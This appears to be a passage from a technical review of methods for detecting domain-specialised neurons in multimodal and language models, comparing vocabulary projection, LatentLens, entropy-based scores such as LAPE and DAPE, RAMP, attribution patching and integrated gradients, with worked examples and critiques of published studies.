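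For each image, the researchers scored neurons on the first noun of the caption, took the top 100 and projected their output vectors onto the vocabulary. They called a neuron interpretable if at least seven of its top ten tokens were English dictionary words of three or more letters, and half the neurons passed. This filter doesn't test whether the words suit the image, so the researchers measured that separately with CLIPScore. The lists averaged 23.43, close to the 23.62 of GPT-J's own captions. When the researchers paired images with other images' neurons, the score was 21.74. A neuron in layer 14, for example, responded to horses, and its top tokens included "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

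The interpretable neurons also responded to the part of the image that showed the object. Across 12 object categories, the patches that most activated these neurons matched the object's outline better than the patches that most activated random neurons in the same layers. In a separate test with ten image categories, neurons chosen for one category were more active on new images of that category than on images of the others.

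Some high-scoring neurons were less specific. The paper lists the 20 highest-scoring entries for each of seven images, and one layer-9 neuron appears in five of these lists. Its top tokens include "lihood", "Advertisements" and a symbol that starts code comments. The neuron evidently contributes to many captions, but its top tokens don't show how.

Finally, the researchers ablated neurons in order of their scores, starting with the highest. Removing 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of GPT-J's feedforward neurons, cut the probability of the chosen caption word by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. This is good evidence that the model needed the high-scoring neurons for that word, but weaker evidence that their projections explain why, because the ranking used gradients and neurons with unreadable word lists could also score highly. A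 fall in one word's probability also doesn't show that other words were unaffected, which matters for calling the neurons specialised.

### Scoring neurons where the word is written

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, took up the same task in LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The final version (2024) added mPLUG-Owl2. They score each neuron without gradients, by multiplying its activation by its projection onto the word the model is about to write. The formula from the previous section applies here because they measured the activation at the last text position, where the model makes its prediction, and not at an image patch.

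| | Schwettmann and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they measure the neuron | At an image patch | At the position that produces the word |
| Score | Value times gradient | Activation times projection |
| Effects through later layers | Included, approximately | Left out |
| Where the top neurons are | Mostly layers 5–10 of 28 | Mostly higher layers |

The layers in the last row may differ partly because of how the neurons were scored. A score that counts only direct effects favours neurons near the output.

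Pan and colleagues compared their score with the gradient method and with a baseline that picked the neurons with the highest activations. For a picture of a church, their top neuron in LLaVA had the tokens "church", "Church", "churches", "Kirche" and "Kirchen". The gradient method's top neuron had "dex", "igung", "nomin" and "pill". Across 1,000 images, they measured how closely the top neurons' tokens resembled the nouns in the caption. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, their method scored 0.794 in LLaVA, the gradient method 0.652 and the activation baseline 0.236.

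The comparison favours their method by design. The method selects neurons partly because their output vectors project strongly onto "church", so finding "church" among their top tokens is not very surprising. The gradient method has no such advantage. A low score for its neurons could mean that they don't matter, or that they matter in ways a word list cannot show.

They also tested whether the selected neurons depended on the arrangement of the picture. They shuffled the visual tokens before passing them to the language model, selected the top neurons again and calculated the share that stayed the same:

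$$r_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{|S_k|}$$

Here $S_k$ and $S'_k$ are the top $k$ neurons before and after shuffling. If 80 of the top 100 neurons remain in the top 100 after shuffling, $r_{100}$ is 0.8. Shuffling had little effect on the selection, and the overlap was higher than for the gradient method. The researchers took this as evidence that the neurons are sensitive to visual concepts wherever they appear.

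There are two reasons to read less into the shuffling result. First, the shuffle happens after the encoder has processed the intact picture, so each visual token may already carry information about its surroundings. Second, the overlap counts only nouns that appear in both captions. If the model writes "dog" both times, neurons that strongly promote "dog" are likely to rank highly both times, whatever effect the image tokens had. The second reason also applies to the paper's finding that images sharing a noun share many top neurons. Comparing these neurons with the ones that score highest when the model writes "dog" in answer to a text-only prompt would help to show which respond to the image and which only help to produce the word.

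Their heatmaps bear more directly on vision. In LLaVA, the neurons they selected for "man" and "hat" at a text position also responded at image positions, and were most active on the matching parts of the picture. The evidence from interventions is more anecdotal. Adding noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for "leaves" removed that word from the caption, and doing the same for "branches" produced gibberish. Adding noise to five random neurons left the caption unchanged. Editing output vectors also made LLaVA call a bird a cat, in the original picture and in another picture of a bird, without changing its caption for a river. The edit affects which word the model writes, so it could work even if the neurons hadn't recognised the bird.

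Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024) extended this line of work with another attribution method, NAM, in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. They report that NAM can identify what neurons have learned about a particular modality, and that some properties of neurons hold across modalities.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues argue that the vocabulary is a poor reference for image tokens, though the early studies treated it as the natural one. An input embedding represents a token with no context, and a row of the unembedding matrix represents a token the model might write next. A visual token partway through the network may resemble neither, and might be closer to the vector the model forms for a word partway through a sentence, once attention has added some context.

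Their method, LatentLens, looks for such vectors directly:

1. Run about three million image captions through the language model, and store the vectors of their tokens at eight different layers.
2. Take the hidden state of a visual token at any layer, and compute its cosine similarity to every stored vector.
3. Return the closest matches together with the captions they came from.

One match for a patch showing a building was "stories", in a caption about a building "with many stories". In a list of vocabulary tokens, "stories" could just as well refer to fiction. The method can return whole words and phrases and requires no training.

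The researchers compared three lenses on 15 models. They built nine by pairing three language models with three image encoders and training only the projector. The other six were existing models with up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-5 counted a visual token as interpretable if at least one of its top five words described the patch, a related concept or something elsewhere in the image. On 1,020 examples, GPT-5's agreement with human judgements was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

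| Lens | What it compares a visual token with | Interpretable visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Input embeddings of the vocabulary | 32% |
| LogitLens | Rows of the unembedding matrix | 24% |
| LatentLens | Tokens in the context of a caption | 68% |

These are averages over models and layers. In the early layers of the nine purpose-built models, the logit lens made fewer than a quarter of visual tokens interpretable. In most of these models the share rose steeply in later layers, reaching 60% to 80% near the end of the OLMo-based models. With LatentLens, 60% to 85% of visual tokens were interpretable at nearly every layer in nearly all nine models. The tuned lens, which corrects the logit lens for differences between layers, did not help.

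A low logit-lens score is therefore weak evidence that an image token carries no meaning. Huo and colleagues' *MMNeuron* uses the same lens to follow image tokens through the layers, so the same caution applies to its early-layer results.

LatentLens also suggests why the embedding comparison performed so poorly. Visual tokens entering the language model were often most similar to text vectors from its middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, rather than its input layer, a pattern Krojer and colleagues call the "Mid-Layer Leap". In a model combining Qwen2 with the SigLIP encoder, the closest text vectors came from layer 16 regardless of which layer the visual token came from. The projector seems to skip the stage at which the model represents individual words and to produce vectors closer to representations of words in context.

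This weakens the conclusion that Schwettmann and colleagues drew from their first test. The visual tokens in their BEIT and GPT-J model were no closer to suitable word embeddings than random vectors were, but the linear layer may still have translated something. LatentLens works about as well when the projector is linear, and it gives readable results for DINOv2, which, like BEIT, was trained without text. Krojer and colleagues did not test the BEIT and GPT-J model, so it is still unknown whether LatentLens would make its visual tokens readable too.

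When an image contains printed text, the logit lens can return what might come next in the text instead of what the patch shows, because it projects through the unembedding matrix even at image positions. On a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens gave "es" or "potato", as in "couches" and "couch potato". A neuron's top tokens could mislead in the same way. For example, the top tokens of a neuron that responds to couches could include "potato".

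LatentLens made only 33% to 35% of visual tokens interpretable in two of the larger existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, the researchers traced much of this to "hub neighbours", a few text vectors that were the closest match for most visual tokens whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each coordinate to a common mean and spread removed these hubs, and the share of interpretable tokens then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across layers. The choice of captions may also inflate the results, because common nouns such as "man" and "tree" suit many pictures and the judge accepts a word that describes some other part of the image.

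A visual token can also look more like text without holding more information about the image. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) finds that much of the overlap between visual tokens and text lies in a few directions shared across text datasets, and argues that these directions carry no information about the particular image. Removing these directions from the visual tokens let a simple classifier identify objects more accurately from the model's internal states at every depth.

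Like the logit lens, LatentLens describes a whole hidden state, so it does not identify which neurons made a patch resemble "couch". A single neuron's output vector could be compared with the stored vectors, but a close match would be harder to find because one neuron usually supplies only a small part of a state. The researchers also haven't tested whether the information in these descriptions affects what the model writes.

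### When an image becomes readable, and whether the model uses it

The logit lens can still find a lot of information in image tokens if one looks beyond the top word. In *ENCODED BUT UNUSED* (October 2026), Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 images. At every layer, they projected the visual tokens inside the object's outline onto the vocabulary and compared the rank of the correct answer with the ranks of the alternatives. For example, if the correct answer is "yellow", it gets the maximum score of 1 when it outranks every other colour, even if it is only the 900th most likely token. They then used a logistic regression on the scores from all layers to decide whether the tokens contained evidence for the correct answer.

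For colours in LLaVA, this method had a ROC-AUC of 0.97, meaning it would score a colour the object has above one it lacks about 97% of the time. A method based on the colour word's highest probability in any layer had a ROC-AUC of 0.79. The ranks far down the list evidently hold information that the top few tokens don't show.

Veikherman and colleagues found no single layer at which visual content becomes readable. The sampled tokens from a plate were uninformative in LLaVA's early layers and decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards. But "hat" and "bowl" were the top words for their objects in the earliest layers, with "red" and "glass" appearing later. Over the whole dataset, evidence generally grew stronger with depth. In Qwen, evidence about material was strong early on, while evidence about colour and the object's identity rose sharply near the end.

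They also found that a model can encode the right answer without giving it. In an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the visual tokens contained evidence for both the object and its correct attribute. The lower bounds, 77.5% and 61.0%, assume that the method finds no evidence at least as often when there is none as when noise partly hides the object.

An intervention gave some support to this diagnosis. When the researchers strengthened attention to the object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where they had detected evidence and 12% of those where they had not. The difference suggests that the evidence was often usable. But three-quarters of the errors in the first group remained, so finding the right word in an image token does not mean that strengthening attention will make the model output it. Similarly, a neuron that writes "yellow" at an image position may have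 no effect on the answer if later layers don't use it.

### Concepts that need more than one token

When a noun had several tokens, Pan and colleagues scored neurons using only the first, as did Schwettmann and colleagues. For "fire hydrant", this score would measure support for "fire", and so might select neurons for flames or fire engines. This matters for specialised domains because many technical terms in medicine or remote sensing also span several tokens.

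Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by removing the object from the picture. They generated images of 80 everyday objects and used the image generator's attention to locate the object in each one. They then replaced the corresponding patches with noise inside the vision encoder and had the model caption both versions. For a picture of a man sitting next to a red fire hydrant, LLaVA-NeXT's caption became "a person sitting on the grass". They measured a neuron's response to the object as the difference in its average activation between the two captions.

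For each image, they took the 100 neurons with the largest difference. A neuron that made this list for more images, and by a larger margin, received a higher degree of membership in the object's group, from 0 to 1. Because these groups are fuzzy sets, a polysemantic neuron can belong strongly to one concept and weakly to another. They then kept the neurons with the top 20% of membership values. The groups averaged 601 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT and 847 in Janus-Pro, or 0.17% and 0.26% of the feedforward neurons examined.

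The masking was well targeted, since it made the images match the object's name much less closely, while hiding the same number of random patches made little difference. It is less clear that the masking found better neurons. For single-token names in LLaVA-NeXT, the top tokens of the selected neurons had a BERTScore of 0.560, against 0.549 for the method of Pan and colleagues and 0.533 for the gradient method. The margins were even smaller in Janus-Pro, where the gradient method scored highest on one of the three similarity measures. These measures also rely on the vocabulary projection that the method was designed to avoid, and they may give too low a score to neurons that contribute to a concept without promoting its name.

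Removing the hydrant also changes the caption the model writes, so a neuron's average activation can change because of the missing object or the different words. Using the same fixed caption with both versions of the picture would remove the second cause. Neurons whose activation still changed would be better candidates for recognising the hydrant itself.

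## How are domain-specialised neurons detected?

Detection methods run labelled inputs through a model, score every neuron and keep those with the most extreme scores. Most use activation statistics, which compare how often or how strongly a neuron fires in each domain. Others use attribution, as Schwettmann and colleagues did for captions. These approaches can select very different neurons from the same model. For example, a neuron that determines the answer to an addition problem may fire about as often on poetry as on arithmetic, so activation statistics would miss it.

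### Counting how often a neuron fires

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is the score that Tang and colleagues introduced in their search for language-specific neurons. Later studies have reused it with few changes, most recently *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). The procedure works for any set of domains:

1. Collect about the same number of tokens from each domain. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language.
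2. Run them through the model. For each neuron and domain, count the tokens on which the activation is above zero.
3. Divide each count by the number of tokens in the domain. The result is the activation probability, $p_k$ for domain $k$.
4. Discard every neuron whose activation probability is below a threshold in all domains. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, pooled over neurons and languages.
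5. Divide each remaining neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one.
6. Compute the entropy of the result.
7. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model.
8. Assign each of these to every domain in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold from step 4.

Steps 5 and 6 in symbols are

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j} \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

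The entropy is zero if the neuron fires in only one domain, and reaches its maximum if the neuron fires equally often in all of them. With natural logarithms, the maximum for five domains is $\log 5$, or about 1.61 nats.

The method is simple to run because it needs no gradients and stores only one counter per neuron and domain. Most of the computation goes into processing the text, which came to 700 million tokens for Tang and colleagues' seven languages.

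Tang and colleagues describe the threshold after the 1% cut, but their counts suggest that they applied it first. Llama-2 70B has 2.29 million neurons, so 1% is about 22,900, and they report around 23,000 language-specific neurons. Applying the threshold last would probably have removed some of them. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) explicitly filters before ranking. The order matters because the lowest 1% can fill up with neurons that rarely fire if they aren't filtered out first.

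### When the lowest entropy belongs to a nearly silent neuron

The four invented neurons below show how this can happen. The table gives their activation probabilities in five visual domains.

| Neuron | Medical | Satellite | Documents | Driving | Everyday | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Nearly silent | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.53 |
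| Frequent | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Shared | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The selective neuron's probabilities add up to 0.40. Dividing by this sum gives shares of 0.75, 0.05, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075, and the entropy is

$$0.75(0.288) + 2 \times 0.05(2.996) + 2 \times 0.075(2.590) \approx 0.90$$

where the numbers in brackets are the negative logarithms of the shares. The nearly silent neuron's probabilities add up to only 0.00034, but its shares are 0.88 and four times 0.029, which gives an entropy of about 0.53. It therefore ranks as much more specialised, although it fires on just 3 in every 10,000 medical tokens. Dividing by the sum discards the overall firing rate. A neuron that fired a thousand times as often in every domain would have the same score.

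Small samples make this worse. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) used 30,000 word tokens per language. In samples of that size, the nearly silent neuron would fire about nine times in its preferred domain and 0.3 times on average in each of the other four. There is roughly a 30% chance that it would not fire in any of those four, which would make its measured entropy zero, the lowest possible value.

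Tang and colleagues' threshold prevents this. In Llama-2 70B it was 0.515, which would easily exclude the nearly silent neuron. But it would also exclude the selective neuron, which fires at least ten times as often on medical images as on anything else. Of the neurons in the table, only the frequent one and the shared one would pass.

In Llama-2 70B, a "French neuron" found with LAPE is active on more than half of all French tokens. It may well detect that the text is in French. A neuron that responds only to French question words would be active on far too few tokens to qualify, even if it were never active on any other language.

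The number of languages also affects how strict the threshold is. Only 5% of neuron-language pairs lie above the 95th percentile, so with seven languages, between 5% and 35% of neurons can pass, depending on how many pass for several languages at once. Rahmanisa and colleagues kept the 95th percentile but compared 18 languages, which raises the upper limit to 90%.

### DAPE and its threshold

Domain activation probability entropy (DAPE) is the same score applied to visual domains. Huo and colleagues ran image-question pairs from five datasets through LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, with roughly equal numbers of tokens per domain, and computed

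$$\mathrm{DAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

for every neuron. They kept the lowest 1% separately in the vision encoder, the projector and the language model, because neurons in these parts can have different activation patterns.

The formula in the paper has $p_k$ where it should have $p'_k$. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the surrounding text refers to the normalised probabilities. As printed, the formula would give a score of zero to a neuron that fires on every token in every domain, because $\log 1 = 0$, and so would rank it as perfectly specialised.

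The paper keeps only part of Tang and colleagues' safeguard against nearly silent neurons. It describes a threshold for assigning selected neurons to domains, without giving its value, and mentions no filter before the ranking. If the procedure was exactly as described, a nearly silent neuron could take a place in the lowest 1% that would otherwise go to a more active one. A high assignment threshold would leave the nearly silent neuron without a domain, but the more active one would still be excluded. The code may include the filter, since the method otherwise follows LAPE closely.

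Some indirect evidence suggests that nearly silent neurons did not dominate the selection. The lowest 1% of LLaVA-NeXT's language model is about 3,500 neurons, but the counts for the five domains add up to 5,677, so each neuron was assigned to 1.6 domains on average. When Huo and colleagues kept the lowest 5% instead, the average rose to about three. Unless the threshold was very low, the typical selected neuron was therefore active enough to exceed it in more than one domain, though a neuron assigned to three of five domains is hardly specialised.

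Huo and colleagues found neurons in both vision encoders that never fired on any image. Their probabilities add up to zero, so step 5 would divide by zero. A common fix is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, but the shares are then all zero, and code that treats $0 \log 0$ as zero will give these neurons the best possible score. It is safer to remove these neurons before step 5.

DAPE also pools image and question tokens. LLaVA-NeXT can turn an image into thousands of tokens, while a question may have only about 20. A neuron that fired on all 20 question tokens but on none of 2,000 image tokens would have an activation probability of about 0.01, so DAPE mostly measures activations at image positions. In LLaVA-NeXT, this lowers the risk of mistaking a response to medical vocabulary for a response to medical images. The image comes before the question in the prompt, and each position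 in the language model receives information only from earlier ones, so the question cannot affect activations at image positions. The risk is greater in InstructBLIP, which uses the text of the question when it extracts features from the image. Counting image and text positions separately would make the scores easier to interpret in both models.

### What the entropy score leaves out

LAPE keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropies, so it would still label neurons as specialised if someone divided English articles into two groups at random. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the domain labels, repeating the procedure and checking whether the real labels produce much lower entropies. They can also require a fixed level of specialisation, which allows the search to return no neurons.

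In Armstrong and colleagues' study of academic subjects, no neuron passed the 60% cut-off. In every model, 99% of neurons had at most 38.8% of their activity in any one subject, not far above an even split. Keeping the top 1% would still have produced about 9,400 "subject neurons" across the three models.

Scores also depend on which domains a study compares. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of tokens in French, Spanish and Italian, and on 2% in English and Chinese. In a comparison of French, English and Chinese, its entropy is 0.28 nats, a quarter of the maximum for three languages, so it looks specific to French. If the study adds Spanish and Italian, the entropy rises to 1.19 nats, or 74% of the new maximum, and the neuron no longer looks specialised, even though its firing rates are the same. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LAPE is relative in this way and can't set an absolute threshold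 for a single language.

Wikipedia articles in Vietnamese and French also cover different topics, so some apparent language neurons could be responding to local place names or sports. Rahmanisa and colleagues reduced this problem by using FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences translated into many languages, though its small size is a drawback.

Entropy also can't distinguish a neuron that prefers one domain from a neuron that two domains share. In the table above, the selective and shared neurons both score 0.90. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE counts a low-entropy neuron as language-specific even if several languages share it. Such sharing is common. Tang and colleagues' counts for Llama-2 70B add up to 34,527 assignments for about 23,000 neurons, an average of 1.5 languages each. *Multilingual Language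 Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* adds the requirement that a neuron have a dominant language.

Besides the problems with gated neurons described earlier, counting activations above zero is sensitive to small shifts in a neuron's mean activation. Suppose a neuron's gate scores on French follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gate is open on 54% of tokens if the mean is 0.1 and on 46% if it is −0.1. With a threshold of 0.515, the neuron can be selected only in the first case.

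Finally, activation probability doesn't measure how much a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron with an activation of 0.01 on every French token has an activation probability of 1, while one with an activation of 5 on a tenth of French tokens and zero on the rest has a probability of 0.1, although its average activation is 50 times as large. The amount added also depends on the length of the neuron's output vector. If two neurons have equal activations, one with an output vector three times as long adds three times as much.

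### Choosing the thresholds

Percentile thresholds adapt to the model. A fixed activation probability threshold of 0.5 might admit many neurons in one model and very few in another, while the 95th percentile always admits the same share of neuron-domain pairs. *Language Arithmetics* uses the 95th percentile to exclude neurons with weak overall activity, and again to decide which languages each remaining neuron belongs to. It also varies the share of selected neurons from 1% to 5%.

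The choice of threshold can considerably affect which neurons are identified. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes LAPE as highly dependent on its thresholds. The minimum activation probabilities in that study were 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. If a study reports only one setting, readers cannot tell whether a slightly different one would identify the same neurons.

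The threshold in step 2 could also be a percentile instead of zero. For example, a neuron could count as active only when the absolute value of its activation is in the top 5% for its layer. This would count strong negative activations and ignore the many activations close to zero, but it would also miss neurons whose effect comes from weak, constant activity.

The entropy accounts for how a neuron's activity differs across languages, whereas two simpler methods select any neuron that is reliably active in one language, even if it is just as active in others. Rahmanisa and colleagues tested a baseline that assigns a neuron to a language if its activation is above zero on every sentence in that language. This selects many neurons, with a lot of overlap between languages, because a neuron that is always active is assigned to all of them. Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with a similar rule,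 which selects any neuron with an activation probability above 95% in a language.

### Measuring how strongly a neuron responds

To include the strength of the response, a score can replace activation probabilities with average activations. Tang and colleagues tried this in a variant of LAPE called LAVE, but averages can be negative, and entropy is undefined for negative shares. Armstrong and colleagues avoided the problem by taking absolute values. They computed the average absolute activation $M_d$ of each neuron in domain $d$, and then its share:

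$$\sigma_d = \frac{M_d}{\sum_{j} M_j + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is there to prevent division by zero.

If the numbers in the earlier table were average absolute activations, the selective neuron's largest share would be 75% and the shared neuron's 48%. A 60% cut-off would keep the selective neuron and reject the shared one, which entropy can't do. The cut-off can also reject every neuron, as it did for academic subjects. But a 60% share is a stricter requirement with ten domains than with four, so results from studies with different numbers of domains aren't directly comparable.

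Like entropy, shares fail to screen out weak neurons. The nearly silent neuron would have a share of 88% and pass easily unless $\epsilon$ were large enough to affect the result. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active neurons but set no minimum activity. A lower limit on $M_d$ would be simple to add.

A score can easily pick up something other than the domain. In a pilot experiment with complete multiple-choice questions, the model's internal states at the last token clustered by the answer letter it was about to give, not by the subject of the question. The researchers therefore removed the answer choices before recording activations.

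A further refinement is to measure the size of what a neuron adds to the residual stream. This is the length of its contribution $mv$, which equals $|m|\,\lVert v\rVert$. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, developed such a score for mixture-of-experts models. Their Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP) computes

$$I_d = \lVert v\rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t} \left(r_t\, m_t\right)^2}$$

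where the sum covers all tokens $t$ from domain $d$, $m_t$ is the neuron's activation and $r_t$ is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert. If the router did not choose that expert, $r_t$ is zero. For a dense model, one can set $r_t$ to 1 throughout.

Squaring gives more influence to rare, strong activations. Over 100 tokens, if one neuron has an activation of 4 on ten tokens and 0 on the rest, the square root of its summed squared activations is 12.6. A neuron with a constant activation of 0.5 gets only 5, even though its average activation is higher. The constant neuron can still score higher overall if its output vector is much longer. Multiplying by output vector lengths of 0.5 and 2, respectively, gives final scores of 6.3 and 10.

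RAMP measures importance within one domain, so finding specialised neurons also requires comparing domains. Zhou and colleagues selected the top neurons in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and measured how much the sets overlapped. To check reliability, they split each domain's documents in half and selected neurons using each half. With the top 6.25% of neurons selected, the two halves of the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model, while different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

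Some of this agreement could come from the router, since two medical texts may go to the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated how much overlap to expect if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, but chosen at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. So specialisation in these models involves both which experts receive the text and which neurons inside those experts contribute most.

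The format of the input also affected which neurons were selected. For texts with the same content or language, sets selected from multiple-choice questions and from free-form generation tasks shared only 35% of their neurons on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. A study that represents medicine with multiple-choice questions and law with essays could therefore mistake neurons that respond to the multiple-choice format for neurons specialised in medicine.

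Armstrong and colleagues found no subject neurons, and there are two possible reasons why these results for mathematics and medicine differ. Zhou and colleagues studied mostly larger models with a different architecture, and their criterion is much easier to satisfy. A neuron that ranks just inside the top 6.25% for medicine and just outside it for mathematics counts as exclusive to medicine, even if its contributions to both are almost equal. Two domains can therefore have quite different top sets even if no single neuron strongly prefers either one.

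The length of a contribution also doesn't indicate its direction. A neuron may add a long vector that other neurons cancel or that later layers don't use, so one has to look at the output to find out whether the neuron affects the answer.

### Estimating a neuron's effect on an answer

Ablating Llama-2 7B's neurons one at a time would take 352,256 runs per prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these ablations at once. Han and colleagues used it to compare neurons across their 46 tasks.

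The method needs a minimal pair, which consists of two nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Let $m_i$ be neuron $i$'s activation on the original prompt and $m'_i$ its activation on the alternative. The answers are $y$ and $y'$, here 101 and 102. The score is

$$s_i = (m_i - m'_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} \qquad L = \mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y')$$

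The logit difference $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer on the original prompt. Its gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes with the neuron's activation. Multiplying this gradient by the neuron's activation on the original prompt minus its activation on the alternative prompt estimates how far $L$ would fall if the second activation replaced the first.

To search for specialised neurons in this way:

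1. Write many minimal pairs for each task, and choose several tasks per domain.
2. Run both prompts of each pair and record every neuron's activations.
3. Compute the gradient of $L$ for all neurons with one backward pass.
4. Calculate the scores and combine them over pairs.
5. Keep the highest-scoring neurons for each task. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1%.
6. Compare the sets. Specialised neurons should recur in tasks from one domain and be rare in the others.

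Activations are easiest to match if both prompts have the same number of tokens, because each neuron has a separate activation at every position. Researchers must also decide how to combine scores with opposite signs, because a neuron that supports the right answer in half the pairs and opposes it in the rest could have an average score of zero despite having a large effect in every pair.

The next table illustrates, with invented numbers, why the prompts should be so similar.

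| What the neuron does | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Gradient of $L$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on any arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Raises all numbers equally | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps to select the last digit | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The arithmetic neuron responds to the topic, which is the same in both prompts, so subtracting its activations gives zero. The neuron that promotes all numbers raises the logits of both answers by the same amount, so $L$ doesn't change. Only the neuron that helps distinguish 101 from 102 gets a nonzero score.

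Schwettmann and colleagues scored neurons at image patches by multiplying each activation by the gradient, without subtracting anything. Here, that method would give the arithmetic neuron 2.0 and the last-digit neuron 1.2, so the neuron for the general topic would rank higher.

Because of this cancellation, attribution patching can miss essential neurons. It would give the arithmetic neuron a score of zero because the neuron does the same in both prompts, even though later layers might use its output to identify the input as a sum. The neurons it misses are often the ones that LAPE finds. Using attribution patching to find neurons that respond to French would require pairs of prompts that differ in language, such as a sentence and its translation. These prompts would differ in nearly every token, so the scores would include many other effects.

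Han and colleagues therefore identify the neurons that produce particular answers and infer specialisation from how much these sets overlap between tasks. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, two tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. Even within a domain, most of a task's top neurons were not shared. Unlike LAPE's 1% rule, this comparison could have found no specialisation, because the two averages could have been equal.

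Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar answers. Arithmetic problems have numbers as answers, and questions about other people's reactions often have emotions. A neuron that only helps to write the word "anger" could recur in several social tasks without contributing to social reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but couldn't solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from reasoning, but did not separate formal, social and physical reasoning from one another. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways besides reasoning ability. Han and colleagues also checked the selected neurons by replacing their activations and measuring the loss of accuracy.

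Such a check is necessary because a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose $L$ rises by 3 as a neuron's activation increases from 0 to 1, and stays flat above 1. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is zero, but replacing the activation with 0 would lower $L$ by 3.

Integrated gradients, an older and more expensive method, deals with this case. It raises the activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

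$$\mathrm{IG}_i = m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha m_i)}{\partial m_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $P(\alpha m_i)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is set to a fraction $\alpha$ of its actual activation. In the example above, with $L$ in place of $P$, the gradient is 3 along half the path and 0 along the other half. The average gradient is 1.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the correct effect of 3.

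Dai, Dong and colleagues used integrated gradients in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022) to find "knowledge neurons", which contribute strongly to a particular fact, such as the capital of a country. They compared several prompts that worded the fact differently and kept the neurons that the prompts had in common, which helps remove neurons tied to a particular phrasing. Their method is a forerunner of current attribution methods, but they used it to find neurons behind single facts, not whole domains. To search a domain, one would have to repeat the procedure over many facts, then test whether the same neurons recur. Tang and colleagues ruled the method out for their models because it required too much computation.

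Integrated gradients measure a neuron's effect relative to an activation of zero. A neuron that supports every answer about geography therefore scores highly on each geographical fact. Attribution patching removes that shared contribution, so it is better suited to finding what distinguishes one answer from another. Researchers looking for neurons that support a whole domain may want to keep the shared contribution.

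### Comparing the scores

The costs below exclude any later ablation.

| Score | What it measures | Cost | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability entropy (LAPE, DAPE) | How unevenly a neuron's firing is spread over domains | Forward passes only | A neuron that almost never fires, if there is no minimum; otherwise a gate that opens often but adds little |
| Share of average absolute activation | How much of a neuron's activity falls in one domain | Forward passes only | A weak neuron, or one with a very short output vector |
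| Activation times output norm (RAMP) | The size of the vectors a neuron adds in a domain | Forward passes, plus the length of each output vector | A neuron whose contribution is cancelled or unused, or that only just misses another domain's top set |
| Integrated gradients | A neuron's effect on an answer, relative to zero activation | Many gradient calculations per prompt | A neuron that supports the general topic or type of answer |
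| Attribution patching | A neuron's effect on the choice between two answers to near-identical prompts | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair | A neuron that only helps to write the answer word, or one whose effect the gradient overestimates |

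## What have searches for specialised neurons in multimodal models found?

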